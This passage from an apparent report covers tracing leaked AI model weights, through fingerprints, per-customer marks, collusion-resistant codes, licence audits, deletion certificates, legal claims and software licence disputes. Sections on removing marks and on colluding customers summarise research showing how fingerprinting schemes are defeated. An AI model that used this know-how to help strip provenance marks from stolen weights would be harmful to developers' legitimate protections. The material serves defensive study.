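A model fingerprint identifies the model that a copy derives from. According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), it works by similarity and needs no secret key. An investigator compares features that the suspect model has anyway with those of a known model. Comparing statistics of the weights requires the file, while comparing answers to chosen questions requires only query access. The users who guessed Miqu's origin from its prompt format and test scores made a rough comparison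 of this kind. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions another case from 2024, in which people queried Llama3-V and found that it was an uncredited derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Llama3-V was eventually withdrawn as a result.

Every customer's copy of a model has the same fingerprint, so a fingerprint can't show which customer's copy leaked. To trace a leak, the developer has to add a customer mark to each copy. Many researchers call this mark a fingerprint too. *SEAL* (2025) lists content watermarks as a separate category. These are statistical patterns in a model's text, and they usually come from the software that picks the model's words, so someone with the weights can run the model with other software that leaves the pattern out.

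### Three ways to mark a copy

The most direct method is to change the weights slightly. Suppose the developer picks a million weights for each bit of a 64-bit mark, along with a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. It shifts each weight by 1% of a typical weight's size, in the pattern's direction to write a 1 and in the opposite direction to write a 0. To read the bit from a leaked file, it multiplies each of the million weights by its plus or minus and takes the average. The weights' original values are unrelated to the pattern, so they mostly cancel, leaving a random error of about 0.1% of a typical weight, while the mark contributes 1%. The whole mark uses 64 million weights, less than 1% of a model with 7 billion.

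Reading a mark stored in a model's weights requires the leaked file, because queries don't reveal individual weights. Reordering the weights also moves the mark's pattern out of its expected positions. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to avoid this by putting the mark in combinations of weights that reordering leaves unchanged.

The order of a network's neurons can itself serve as the mark. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the layer still computes the same result. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) marked LLaMA models this way in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*. At each of two places in every layer, they chose one of 256 orders, so each choice stores one byte. The version with 7 billion weights has 32 layers and can hold a 64-byte mark.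 They also used other changes that cancel out, such as multiplying some weights by a number and dividing the next ones by it. All the methods together stored 160 bytes.

To read a byte, the developer applies each of the 256 orders to its original weights and checks which result is closest to the leaked file, so the leaked file alone is not enough.

Reordering neurons took 3.5 seconds in the smaller model and 37 seconds in one with 70 billion weights, both on ordinary processors. In theory this doesn't change the outputs, but computers round the numbers, so the marked copies predicted a different next token between 0.2% and 1.8% of the time.

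The third method uses only queries. The developer trains each customer's copy to give particular answers to a list of secret prompts, and later sends those prompts to a suspected service as any user could. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) used ordinary English sentences as prompts and trained the model to continue each one with a sensible but unusual word. They ranked the model's candidates for the next word, skipped the most likely ones, which together made up 80% of the probability, and picked at random from the next three. On average, the original model would have given the chosen word 1.4% of the time.

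"Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models" reports training 24,576 pairs of prompts and identifying answers into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, without a significant drop in its test scores. An older scheme, which paired natural sentences with random answers, lowered the scores noticeably after 256 pairs. The developer needs many pairs because a service that sees a prompt may recognize it next time. At 100 prompts per test, with none repeated, 24,576 pairs are enough for 245 tests.

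*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a system that combines changes to the weights with secret prompts. It marks mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. When a prompt begins with one of 16 secret phrases, a marked copy sends a token to a particular expert. Together, the 16 experts make up the customer's code.

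In a method tested by Liu and colleagues, the developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes once and adds 16 of them to each customer's copy, which allows 4.3 billion different codes. On the smallest of five models, the training took 1.3 hours on one graphics chip, and marking each copy then took 0.6 seconds. When they had the model file, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer among 10,000 every time. When they could only send queries and read the text replies, they recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials, using 128 queries.

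On average, the marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy, a loss the paper calls negligible. But one model's score on programming tasks fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, and another's score on reading comprehension fell from 45.7% to 38.3%. Customers who pay for accuracy might well notice drops of that size.

### The risk of accusing an innocent customer

Compression or further training may have altered the mark in a leaked copy, so the developer has to accept an imperfect match. The more errors the developer accepts, the more likely an innocent customer's mark is to match by chance.

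Suppose each customer has a random 64-bit mark and the developer accepts up to 12 mismatched bits. Each bit of an innocent customer's mark agrees with the leaked file's with probability one half, like a coin toss. There are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible results of 64 tosses. The number of results with at most 12 mismatches is

C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,12) ≈ 4.2 × 10^12

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits are wrong. Dividing the second number by the first gives a probability of about 2.3 in 10 million. With 200 innocent customers, the chance that at least one of them matches is about 1 in 22,000. If the developer accepted 16 mismatches, this would rise to about 1 in 130.

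If the mark in a leaked copy is intact, it will match the leaker's mark much better than any other customer's. The risk of blaming the wrong customer is greatest when the mark is too damaged for the leaker to stand out.

Longer marks make a chance match to the wrong customer much less likely. A random byte is right only once in 256 tries, so even a few correct bytes are strong evidence. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that if 8 of the 64 bytes match, the probability of a chance match is around one in 100 million. In their scheme, the developer can still identify the customer after most of the mark is lost.

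For secret prompts, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that an unmarked model passes the test:

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

Here M is the number of prompts sent, m is the number of correct answers required, and k is the number of words from which the developer picked each secret answer. With M = 100, m = 60 and k = 3, the limit is about 7 in 10 million.

These figures cover only chance matches. If the developer mixes up two customers' records once in every 1,000 deliveries, that mistake is 22 times as likely as the 1-in-22,000 chance match to point to the wrong customer.

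### Customers who compare copies

Customers can collude by comparing their copies of the model, and a single customer can make the same comparison by buying it under two names. Wherever the copies differ, they have found part of the mark and can change it. Researchers usually assume that colluders can't find or change the mark where all their copies agree.

Suppose three customers with random 64-bit marks compare their copies. Their marks all agree at about 16 positions, and they fill in the other 48 at random. Each customer's mark then matches the leaked copy at about 40 of the 64 positions. That leaves about 24 mismatches, so the 12-mismatch rule clears all three. Out of 200 customers, about six innocent ones would match at least as well by chance.

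Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, found a much better way to assign the bits. The length of his code is

m = 100 c² ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

where c is the largest number of colluders the code has to withstand, ε is the chance of accusing any particular innocent customer, and the brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and a chance of one in a million, ln(1/ε) is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and m is 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits. With 200 customers, the chance of accusing any innocent one is then at most 1 in 5,000.

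For each position in the code, the developer secretly picks a probability p, usually near 0 or 1, and gives each customer a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. Values of p near 0 or 1 make colluders more likely to have the same bit and so leave the position unchanged. Three colluders have the same bit 73% of the time when p is 0.1, compared with 25% when p is 0.5.

When a copy leaks, the developer scores every customer by comparing the bits in their copy with those in the leaked one. A matching bit adds points, more if the match is rare, and a mismatch subtracts points. If p, the chance that a customer's bit is 1, is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1, a customer with a 1 gains 3 points and a customer with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent customer's average score for that bit is therefore 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.

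The c² comes from how the scores grow. Over m positions, an innocent customer's score drifts from zero by about √m by chance. To keep the chance of a false accusation down to ε, the developer must set the threshold at about √(2m ln(1/ε)). In a version that scores every position, a large group's combined score rises by at least about 2/π per position whatever the colluders do, so the average colluder's score reaches about 2m/(πc). Setting this equal to the threshold gives m = (π²/2) c² ln(1/ε), or about 4.93 c² ln(1/ε).

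Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, proved that this length is enough for very large groups and that 23.79 c² ln(1/ε) is enough for any group of two or more. The second length is about 2,960 bits in the example. Simulations in *Improved versions of Tardos fingerprinting scheme* (2008) suggest that codes can be at least 16 times shorter than the original and still work in practice, which would be under 800 bits. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (2010) gives examples of codes designed for small groups that are 30% to 40% as long as the shortest general codes of the time.

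These savings determine whether a code fits in a model. Fernandez and colleagues stored 160 bytes, or 1,280 bits, in the smaller LLaMA, far too few for Tardos's original code. At the same rate per layer, an 80-layer model would hold 3,200 bits, enough for the code of Laarhoven and de Weger. This comparison is approximate, because colluders would see a whole byte differ whenever one of its bits did.

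PPMoE uses a code of the same type, and Liu and colleagues tested it against colluders who average their weights. Averaging leaves traces of every colluder, because a change found in only one of two copies remains at half strength. With 1,000 customers and the standard 16-symbol code, they could identify every member of groups of up to eight. With 10,000 customers the limit fell to five, and an eight-symbol code failed even against pairs. They did not test colluders who combine their copies in other ways.

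When copies are marked with secret prompts, colluding customers can run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore assign each prompt to about a quarter of the customers, chosen at random. Any three customers then share some prompts, and comparing their copies doesn't reveal those prompts because the copies give the same answer. With 2,048 customers, about 500 prompts per copy were enough to identify one of three colluders almost every time.

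Larger groups of colluders are harder to catch this way. The number of prompts in the paper's worst-case guarantee grows as 2^K K^(K+1), where K is the size of the group, so going from three colluders to five multiplies it by more than 700. The value given by Tardos's formula grows less than threefold over the same range. According to the paper, large groups are unlikely because a group of five has to run five models to answer each request.

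### Quantization, fine-tuning and merging

People who get hold of a model often change it for ordinary reasons. They quantize it to fit a smaller machine, fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), or merge it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights. The table gives the percentage of the mark that the developer could still read correctly.

| Mark | Tested by | After quantization | After fine-tuning | After merging with another model |
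|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered neurons in LLaMA, 7 billion weights | Fernandez and colleagues | 100% at 3 bits, or 72% with a faster reading method | 100%, in one model | Not tested |
| 1,024 secret prompts in Llama-3.1-8B | Nasery, Hayase and colleagues | Not tested | 77% | 61% in equal shares, 11% if the marked copy makes up a fifth |
| PPMoE codes in five models, 7 to 31 billion weights | Liu and colleagues | At 4 bits, 100% from the file and at least 84% from queries | At least 98% | Not tested |

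The smallest Miqu file uses about 2.9 bits per weight, close to the 3-bit test. A mark made by reordering neurons would therefore probably have been readable in all three leaked files, although their weights were rounded by a different method than in the test. Mensch said only that the file was watermarked, so Mistral may have used a different kind of mark.

Fine-tuning does more damage to secret prompts, because new training can overwrite the trained answers. When Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put in 8,192 prompts instead of 1,024, the share that survived fell to just over 60%, but the number that survived rose from about 790 to more than 4,900. Leaving out the steps that protected the model's other abilities raised survival to 97% of 1,024 prompts, but lowered the model's average test score from 61.1 to 58.0.

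Another query-based scheme, described in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), did better. Its test succeeded every time on three models of 1 to 8 billion weights, both after fine-tuning on chat data and when a second program paraphrased the answers. Two earlier schemes succeeded at most 40% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

Merging the marked copy in equal shares would leave barely enough working secret prompts to pass the 60-out-of-100 test. The test fails if the marked copy makes up only a fifth of the mixture, but that mixture also contains much less of the stolen model.

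These experiments mostly test one change at a time, but a real copy may go through several, as Senku did. The PPMoE tests also used only light fine-tuning, with 300 steps of two examples each. A company that adapts a stolen model for its own business would probably train it for much longer.

### Deliberate removal

Marks are much less robust against people who try to remove them. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows their method can erase the mark without harming the model, for the same reason that the developer could add it without harm. The developer could then still recognize the model as an unauthorized copy by its fingerprint, but couldn't tell which customer's it was. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a later thesis that includes this method, repeats the warning.

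Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested ten query-based schemes against a dishonest company that hosts a stolen model and knows how the scheme works, but not the developer's secrets. They defeated most of the schemes completely while keeping the model useful to ordinary users. One of these was the secret-prompt scheme that Nasery, Hayase and colleagues had published earlier the same year.

Those results apply to a model behind somebody else's service, where the host controls the model's inputs and outputs. If the leaker publishes the file, the developer can run the model on its own machines, where the host has no such control.

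PPMoE's mark survived when Liu and colleagues tried to remove it by retraining the model, knowing the method but not the secret phrases. They didn't test it against a host that tries to recognize and evade the developer's queries. Other researchers have had little time to attack PPMoE, which dates from November 2026. Somebody broke ArrowCloak, the scrambling scheme, after only about a year.

A developer can make removal harder by using several unrelated marks and keeping some secret. A leaker who finds one mark then can't be sure there are no others.

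### What a match proves

A good match shows that the leaked weights came from the copy made for a particular customer, but not who took them or why. The mark would be the same whether an employee leaked the file, the customer passed it on deliberately, or an outsider stole it from the customer or intercepted the delivery. Liu and colleagues present marks as a way to hold the responsible customer accountable, but the adversaries they consider include people who obtain the weights through a weakness in the supply chain. A match gives the developer a reason to question the customer, and perhaps a legal claim, but identifying the person requires other evidence, such as the customer's logs or a confession.

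The customer may also claim that the leak came from the developer, which knows every mark and can recreate any customer's copy. The developer can prepare for this by adding the mark only at delivery, keeping no marked copy, and depositing a sealed list of marks with an outside party beforehand. If the mark uses secret prompts, the developer can calculate the answers from a secret key, as Nasery, Hayase and colleagues suggest to protect against false claims of ownership.

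Marking a copy can take only seconds, so a developer could use a different mark for each of a customer's data centers, or even for each administrator who downloads the model. That would narrow the search for the source of a leak to fewer people. It works less well if customers copy the package freely once they have it, as Cohere allows, because all those copies have the same mark.

For the same reason, marks don't help against over-deployment. A cloned server has the same mark as the original, and the developer doesn't see either server.

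A mark can't identify the customer behind a leak until the copy surfaces. Suppose 20% of leakers publish the file or offer a service based on it, somebody recognizes the model in 80% of those cases, and the mark is readable in 90% of the recognized copies. The developer identifies the customer in about 14% of leaks. A perfect mark would raise this only to 16%, because the other 84% of copies stay private or unrecognized. An employee who knows about the mark may decide not to leak the model, but a more determined one may pass the file on privately instead of publishing it.

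Marks are most valuable when many people have received the model. If each copy of LLaMA had carried a separate mark, Meta could have identified which researcher had received the leaked copy within minutes of the torrent's appearance. A mark could also show which sealed appliance the weights came from after an attack that left no tamper marker.

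## Audit rights and duties in model contracts

A license audit uses the vendor's contractual right to inspect what the customer has installed and compare it with what the customer bought. Unlike a customer mark, an audit doesn't depend on a leaked copy turning up. Contracts for self-hosted models also set duties, such as reporting a breach and deleting the model when the contract ends, and the developer can sue a customer who ignores them.

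### From notice to settlement

A vendor has no general right to enter a customer's data center, so it can audit only if the customer accepted an audit clause at the time of purchase. The audit starts with a letter, which Mistral AI's terms for models on customers' own hardware require ten business days in advance. Mistral may audit each customer once a year. Microsoft describes its audit as a formal, mandatory review and uses an independent auditor.

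The two sides then agree on which subsidiaries, sites and machines the audit covers and for what period. The auditor usually works from the customer's own list of machines.

The next step is to count the customer's software and processors. The customer's administrators may run an inventory script, a small program that lists the software and processors on each machine, or the customer may fill in a declaration, which is cheaper but relies more on trust. NVIDIA's evaluation license for software and models, for example, requires customers to confirm their compliance in writing when the company asks. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, says one of Microsoft's main agreements also provides for self-audits in some circumstances.

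The auditor compares the count with the purchase records, which can be difficult because counting rules vary between licenses. NVIDIA sells some licenses per graphics chip and others per machine, so a server with eight chips may need eight licenses or one. Under Cohere's terms for North, its workplace assistant, a former user still counts until 90 days after the customer has fully closed the account.

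The customer can dispute the result, for example by arguing that the script counted a machine twice or that the vendor's records omit licenses bought from a reseller. Most of these disputes are about money. In the usual settlement, the customer buys the missing licenses and the vendor drops its claim for past use. A broadly worded release of claims could also cover copies that the audit missed, so a developer worried about leaks should check the wording carefully.

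### Eight licenses and eleven servers

Suppose a company has licenses for 8 servers at $100,000 a year each. Its administrators run the script and declare 11 servers. The company objects that one of the extra servers is only a spare, but the contract counts every installation, so the company owes an additional $300,000 for the year.

Under NVIDIA (2026), the customer pays reasonable audit costs if it has underpaid by more than 5% of the amount owed or if the audit finds a material breach. Here the company owed $1.1 million and underpaid by 27%. If the three servers had run for only one month, it would have underpaid by $25,000 out of $825,000, or 3%, and the vendor might have had to pay for the audit.

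Now suppose that one of the administrators had copied the weights to a portable drive and put it in a desk drawer. The script checks only servers, and the administrator doesn't declare the drive, so the count is still 11. After the company buys three more licenses, the auditor reports that it complies with its contract.

A more thorough script could look for the model file itself by its hash, a short code computed from the file's entire contents. This would find an exact copy under a different name, but quantizing the weights, or changing a single byte, produces a different hash. The script could instead list every file larger than 20 gigabytes, but somebody would have to sort through backups, videos and virtual disks. Neither search covers a drive that isn't plugged in, and an audit clause doesn't let anyone search an employee's home.

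Advance notice of an audit makes violations even easier to hide. Ten business days is plenty of time to delete three cloned servers, though purchase records or the virtualization software's logs may show that they existed. Careless departments rarely delete the evidence, because they don't know they have broken the license. An audit can therefore have a good chance of catching accidental over-deployment, a lower chance of catching deliberate over-deployment, and almost no chance of catching leaks.

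### What the published terms require

Developers negotiate many of these contracts privately, but some publish standard terms. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) apply to customers who buy through a cloud provider or reseller, and Mistral has separate terms for direct customers. Cohere's *client license agreement*, last updated in July 2026, covers products bought through a partner, but Cohere does not appear to have published its contract for private deployments it sells directly. NVIDIA's general agreement for enterprise software covers its AI products. Google's published terms for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud cover Google's own models.

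| Terms | Copying | Records and reports | Inspection | Notice of a breach | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, direct sale | Left to the main agreement | Quarterly count, if the license limits use | Yearly, 10 business days' notice, access to premises and systems | Immediately, even if only suspected | Left to the main agreement |
| Mistral AI, through a reseller | Use on the customer's own infrastructure, no resale as a standalone product | No regular report | Yearly, 30 business days' notice, neutral outside auditor | Immediately | Destroy all copies and certify within 7 days |
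| Cohere, through a partner | No distribution to third parties | Usage report on Cohere's form | 10 days' notice, in business hours | No specific clause | Delete within 5 days, certify on request |
| NVIDIA | Customer may reproduce the software within its license | Complete records, kept until 3 years after the term | Yearly, or more often after a violation, with no stated notice period | Immediately, even if only suspected | Destroy promptly, certify on request |
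| Google, air-gapped | Reasonable number of backup copies of software | Access logs and custody records | Under a clause in the main agreement | Promptly | Delete all copies of software |

Most of these terms restrict what customers may do with copies more than how many they may make. This is sensible, since a customer needs backups and may need to install the model on several machines. But an auditor who finds a second copy of the weights hasn't necessarily found a violation.

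Google's terms have the most useful provisions on evidence. They limit access to named staff with a legitimate need, and they require access logs, restrictions on external storage devices, building surveillance and a record of who has custody of the storage media. A customer that does this has a fair chance of noticing an administrator copying the model to a portable drive. The published terms don't give Google routine access to the logs, although the customer must cooperate with Google's investigation after a breach. For inspection, the terms refer to a "Reporting Verification" clause in the main agreement, which they don't reproduce.

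The terms also require customers who operate the system themselves to install each new software release within 30 days of Google's notice. If that applies to an appliance like Cirrascale's, a customer who stays on an old version for a year has probably broken the contract, and the missed update gives Google a better reason to ask questions.

The audit clause in Mistral's reseller terms covers compliance with the sections on the license and on what happens at termination, but not the section containing the duty to keep the weights confidential. An auditor could still find a confidentiality breach, since unauthorized copies fall under the license, but Mistral couldn't easily use the clause to demand a review of who has been reading the weight files. The clause also doesn't apply to customers who buy through a cloud provider, even if they run the model on their own machines.

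Microsoft's audit terms for Azure Local, its software for on-site servers, cover processor cores rather than model weights. Customers who run the software without a connection must license every core for a year, and Microsoft "reserves the right to audit the core counts and usage." A core count wouldn't reveal a copy of a model on a portable drive. Microsoft's general customer agreement, in a copy on the website of Aspen Solutions, is broader. It requires customers to keep records of the products they use and lets Microsoft verify compliance on 30 days' notice.

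Mistral AI's older *Terms of service* for cloud customers, undated but in existence by October 2024, describe what should happen after a leak in more detail than any of these. An exhibit for customers with access to closed weights limits that access to named employees, each with a unique identifier, and prohibits anyone from exporting the weights from the cloud provider's machines. The customer must report any incident, including a near miss, within 24 hours.

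The exhibit also says that Mistral marks each customer's copy to tell them apart, then destroys its own version of the marked model so that only the customer holds it. If the weights leak, Mistral appoints and pays an independent expert to compare the leaked file with its record of the marks. If the file matches, the customer gets the expert's report, and Mistral may end the contract at once and seek compensation.

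Destroying the marked copy is a precaution against customers blaming a leak on the developer. The exhibit doesn't show whether the watermark in Miqu was specific to one customer, since the terms may date from after that leak. The 2026 terms still mention watermarking for traceability but no longer include the expert or the promise to destroy Mistral's copy.

### What a deletion certificate is worth

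When a license ends, the developer wants the customer to delete the weights but can't check this from outside. Several of the contracts therefore require a deletion certificate, a signed statement that the customer has destroyed its copies.

A certificate has some practical value. Somebody has to look for the copies before signing it, and may find a forgotten test server. If the certificate is false, the developer can use it as evidence in court, and a deliberate lie could amount to fraud. The limits on damages in Mistral's reseller terms and NVIDIA's agreement don't apply to fraud.

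The person who signs to confirm the deletion may not know whether it is complete, though. A manager may sign in good faith because the administrators say they deleted the model, when one of them still has a copy at home. Backups cause a more ordinary problem, because a company that keeps them for 90 days may still have the weights long after the five or seven days that Cohere and Mistral allow.

An auditor who inspects the server can confirm that the model file is gone, and perhaps that somebody overwrote the disk, but can't rule out another copy somewhere else.

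The developer also learns little from a signed certificate, because almost every customer signs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 departing customers still have a copy, knowingly or not, and 45 of them sign. Of the other 950, 940 sign and 10 don't get around to it. Among the 985 who signed, 45 have a copy, or 4.6%, compared with 5% of all departing customers. A missing certificate is more informative, since 5 of the 15 customers who didn't sign have a copy, or 33%.

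If the weights were encrypted, the developer can also stop releasing the decryption key. Leftover encrypted copies are then useless to anyone who hasn't already extracted the key.

### Contract, trade secret and copyright claims

A developer that has reason to suspect a customer, for example because it found that customer's mark in a leaked file, can go to court. The legal ground affects whom it can sue and what it has to prove.

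Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim against the customer. The developer has to show that the customer promised to keep the weights confidential and didn't, but not that the weights are property. NVIDIA and Mistral's reseller terms both exclude confidentiality breaches from their limits on liability, so the damages could far exceed the license fee. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so the developer has no contract claim against a stranger who downloads the weights from a file-sharing site.

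Trade secret law can apply to some people who never signed the contract. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A 2016 European Union directive has a similar test. The owner can sue the person who took the secret and anyone who acquired it knowing, or having reason to know, that it was taken improperly.

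Encryption, access limits, marks and audit clauses can also help a developer meet the requirement of reasonable measures. Even if none of them ever detects a copy, they can help show a court that the developer treated its weights as a secret. A defendant will look for signs of carelessness. In a case over the Miqu model, the defendant would probably have quoted Mensch's comment that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", although Mistral might have replied that its early customers had signed confidentiality agreements. An audit right that the developer has never used could also weaken the developer's case.

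Trade secret protection has other limits. US law lets people discover a secret by reverse engineering a product they obtained legitimately, which is one reason these contracts forbid reverse engineering. Once a model has been public for a year, the developer will find it hard to claim that it is still a secret against someone who downloads it. NVIDIA's agreement ends the duty to protect confidential information five years after disclosure, and some US courts have refused to protect secrets after such a duty expired. Five years is a long time for a language model, but the developer gives up some protection by agreeing to any end date.

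The anti-circumvention rule in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids anyone to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. An administrator who extracts weights from an encrypted file has bypassed a technical measure, unlike one who copies readable weights, but the rule applies only if the encryption protects a copyrighted work.

Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. The argument for protection is that weights result from engineers' creative choices about the training data, the model's structure and the training method. Copyright also protects ordinary computer programs, even in a form that people can't read. The argument against is that an optimization procedure computes the individual numbers and nobody chooses them, while US copyright requires a human author and doesn't extend to functional methods. The European Union's separate database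 right may not fit weights either, because it rewards investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data.

Meta used a copyright procedure when it asked GitHub for a takedown over LLaMA. The request doesn't help establish whether copyright applies, because a website can remove a file without a court ruling on that.

A developer can partly avoid the uncertainty over whether copyright protects model weights. The program that comes with the weights is more clearly a copyrighted work, so breaking a lock that protects the program may be illegal even if the weights aren't copyrighted. NVIDIA's agreement also forbids customers from bypassing encryption or digital rights management in its software, and that promise doesn't depend on copyright.

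### Evidence under a court order

In an audit, the developer sees only what the customer shows it, but in a lawsuit a court can order the customer to hand over evidence. In US federal courts, the developer can use this process, called discovery, to request emails, system logs and copies of disks, inspect premises, and question employees under oath. It can also demand records from outsiders, such as a website that hosted the leaked file or the new employer of an administrator who resigned.

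A specialist examining the customer's server could find signs that someone copied the model's weights to an external drive, even if the drive is no longer connected. Operating systems often record when somebody connects a storage device, and may record its serial number. If the records show that a drive was connected shortly after somebody read the weight file, the developer's lawyers could ask the administrator under oath what was on the drive and where it is now.

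A customer must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it deliberately deletes its logs after that, the judge can tell the jury to presume the logs were unfavorable to the customer. An audit clause has no comparable penalty for secretly deleting logs.

Courts can also avoid the problem of advance notice. If there is a legitimate reason, French judges can order the collection of evidence before a lawsuit begins, in some cases without warning the other side. This matters for Mistral because its partner terms send disputes with customers outside the United States to the courts of Paris. US trade secret law allows a judge to order a seizure without warning, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

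Discovery is a poor way to find a leak. A US court will dismiss a complaint that doesn't contain plausible facts, so a developer with 40 customers can't sue them all to see which one has a stray copy. It first needs a lead, such as a mark, a refused request for a key or a tip from an employee. By then the useful logs may have expired. The customer's lawyers can also use discovery to ask how the mark works and how many people at the developer could have leaked the same file. A court can restrict who sees the answers, but a developer that relies on a secret marking method may hesitate to explain it to a customer's experts.

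### Why customers limit inspections

Audits cost even compliant customers money, because their staff have to compile lists, run scripts and answer questions. The cost can jump if a license shortfall exceeds a set threshold. According to Redress Compliance's *microsoft audit clause bounding language* (2026), a Microsoft customer with a shortfall above 5% pays the auditor's fees and buys the missing licenses at 125% of the current price. On $10 million of licenses, a 4.9% shortfall would cost $490,000, while a 5.1% shortfall would cost $637,500 plus the auditor's fees.

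Redress Compliance sells advice to software customers, so it has an interest in making audits sound alarming. It reports that in negotiations between 2024 and 2026, Microsoft's lawyers accepted 90 days' notice, a limit of one audit every two years, and a threshold of 10%. A customer has to ask for these changes when it renews the contract, before any audit letter arrives. The changes are reasonable protections for a customer that has miscounted its licenses, but the notice period also gives a dishonest customer three months to hide unlicensed use.

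Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for AI models. A bank that runs a model on site to keep its prompts private won't want the developer's staff inspecting those servers. Mistral's direct terms let it do the audit itself, while its reseller terms require an outside company with no competing interests and a professional duty of confidentiality. Cohere promises not to ask for confidential information from the customer's data in its usage reports. Such limits protect the customer without making it much harder to count licenses. They hinder a search for copied weights more, because the auditor may need to examine whole disks.

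At a classified site, the developer may seldom be able to use its contractual right to inspect. An inspector needs a security clearance and a reason to be there, can't bring in an ordinary laptop, and may need permission to take out even a list of machines. NVIDIA has an addendum for US government customers that overrides its standard agreement where the two conflict. If a dispute reaches court, the government can try to withhold evidence by invoking the state secrets privilege. Hospitals and banks are easier to enter, but privacy and banking rules restrict what they may show an outsider.

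The practical compromise is for the customer's own cleared staff to run the inventory and send the developer the count. That may be good enough for billing, but when the developer suspects a leak, it is relying on a declaration from the organization it suspects, and possibly on a script run by the administrator who took the copy.

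## What software license audits and lawsuits have found

Most audits end in a private settlement, so the public record consists mainly of disputes that reached a court. These tend to involve large sums and large customers that refused to pay. But the court papers and reporting on them often reveal how the vendor first learned of the overuse, which usually stays private in a settlement. An audit exposed the overuse in one of the five disputes in the table. In three others, people working for the customer told the vendor, apparently without seeing any harm in it.

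| How the vendor found out | Dispute | Licensed | Installed or used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Quest v. Nike | Database tools, under an agreement from 2001 | Far more than the license allowed, according to Quest | Quest sued in 2018 |
| Customer's declaration | VMware v. Siemens | Server software, under an agreement from 2012 | About 1,400 unlicensed copies in the US, according to VMware | Sued in 2025, no reported ruling on the overuse |
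| Customer's emails | Bitmanagement v. United States | 38 simultaneous users | At least 429,604 installations | $154,400 in damages |
| Accident | Apptricity and the US Army | 5 servers and 150 devices | 93 servers and more than 9,000 devices | $50 million settlement |
| Not reported | SAP v. Diageo | Business software for named users | Two further systems that relied on it | SAP won on liability in 2017 |

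As far as anyone has reported, neither telemetry nor an informant started any of the five.

### Nike's audit

Nike had used Quest Software's database management tools under a license agreement since 2001, according to Techdirt's *Nike, Great Protectors Of IP, Found To Be Infringing On Copyright* (2018). Quest audited Nike in January 2017 and says it found the software deployed well beyond what the agreement allowed. It also accuses Nike of using "pirated keys" to bypass the software's license key system, according to Oregon Intellectual Property's *Software Company Sues Nike for Breach of Contract, Software Piracy* (2018). Nike refused to buy more licenses, and Quest sued in April 2018.

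If Quest is right about the keys, the audit found unpaid use that Quest's license checks could not detect. A program that accepts a pirated key behaves as though the customer had paid, but an auditor's count doesn't depend on the keys.

Nike argued that over-deployment is a breach of contract and not copyright infringement, for which the damages could have been larger. It relied on a 2011 case that Quest brought against DirecTV, according to The ITAM Review's *Nike hit back at Quest*. Nike also pointed out that Quest's agreement with another customer, World Fuel, expressly prohibited pirated keys, but Nike's did not.

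Quest stood to make more money from a larger shortfall. When Quest filed the suit, The ITAM Review noted that one of its owners, the private equity firm Francisco Partners, had been involved with Attachmate, a software company with a reputation for aggressive audits. An auditor's first figure is partly a bargaining position. Quest's account comes from its own complaint, and coverage of the case describes its start but not its outcome.

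### The list from Siemens

VMware's software lets one physical server run many virtual machines. Siemens bought it under a 2012 agreement that the two companies supplemented in 2021, according to Licenseware's *Why a VMware Support List Is Not a License Position*. In September 2024, with the agreement about to expire, Siemens used an option to extend technical support for a year and sent VMware a list of the products it wanted supported. VMware alleges that the list included thousands of copies Siemens had never bought, as CIO Dive reported. The number of unlicensed copies in the United States was about 1,400, according to heise online's *1400 instances without a license?*

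VMware apparently learned of the unlicensed copies from the list, according to Forrester's *VMware/Siemens*. VMware knew what it had sold to Siemens but relied on Siemens to tell it what was running there.

According to GIXtools' *A timeline of Broadcom/VMware and Siemens licensing dispute*, Siemens then threatened legal action on 28 September. On 8 October VMware agreed to support everything on the list, but reserved the right to seek compensation for the overuse. Three weeks later Siemens withdrew the list and sent a shorter one that was closer to VMware's sales records.

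The shorter list may correct a first one that Siemens's staff compiled carelessly, for example by including retired machines. Or the first list may have been accurate, and somebody may have trimmed it after VMware objected. Inspecting the machines could help settle this, but VMware says Siemens refused to cooperate with an audit, according to Techzine's *Early win VMware in lawsuit against Siemens*. Licenseware, which has an interest in the question because it sells license-management software, argues that a company's support request isn't a statement of its license position.

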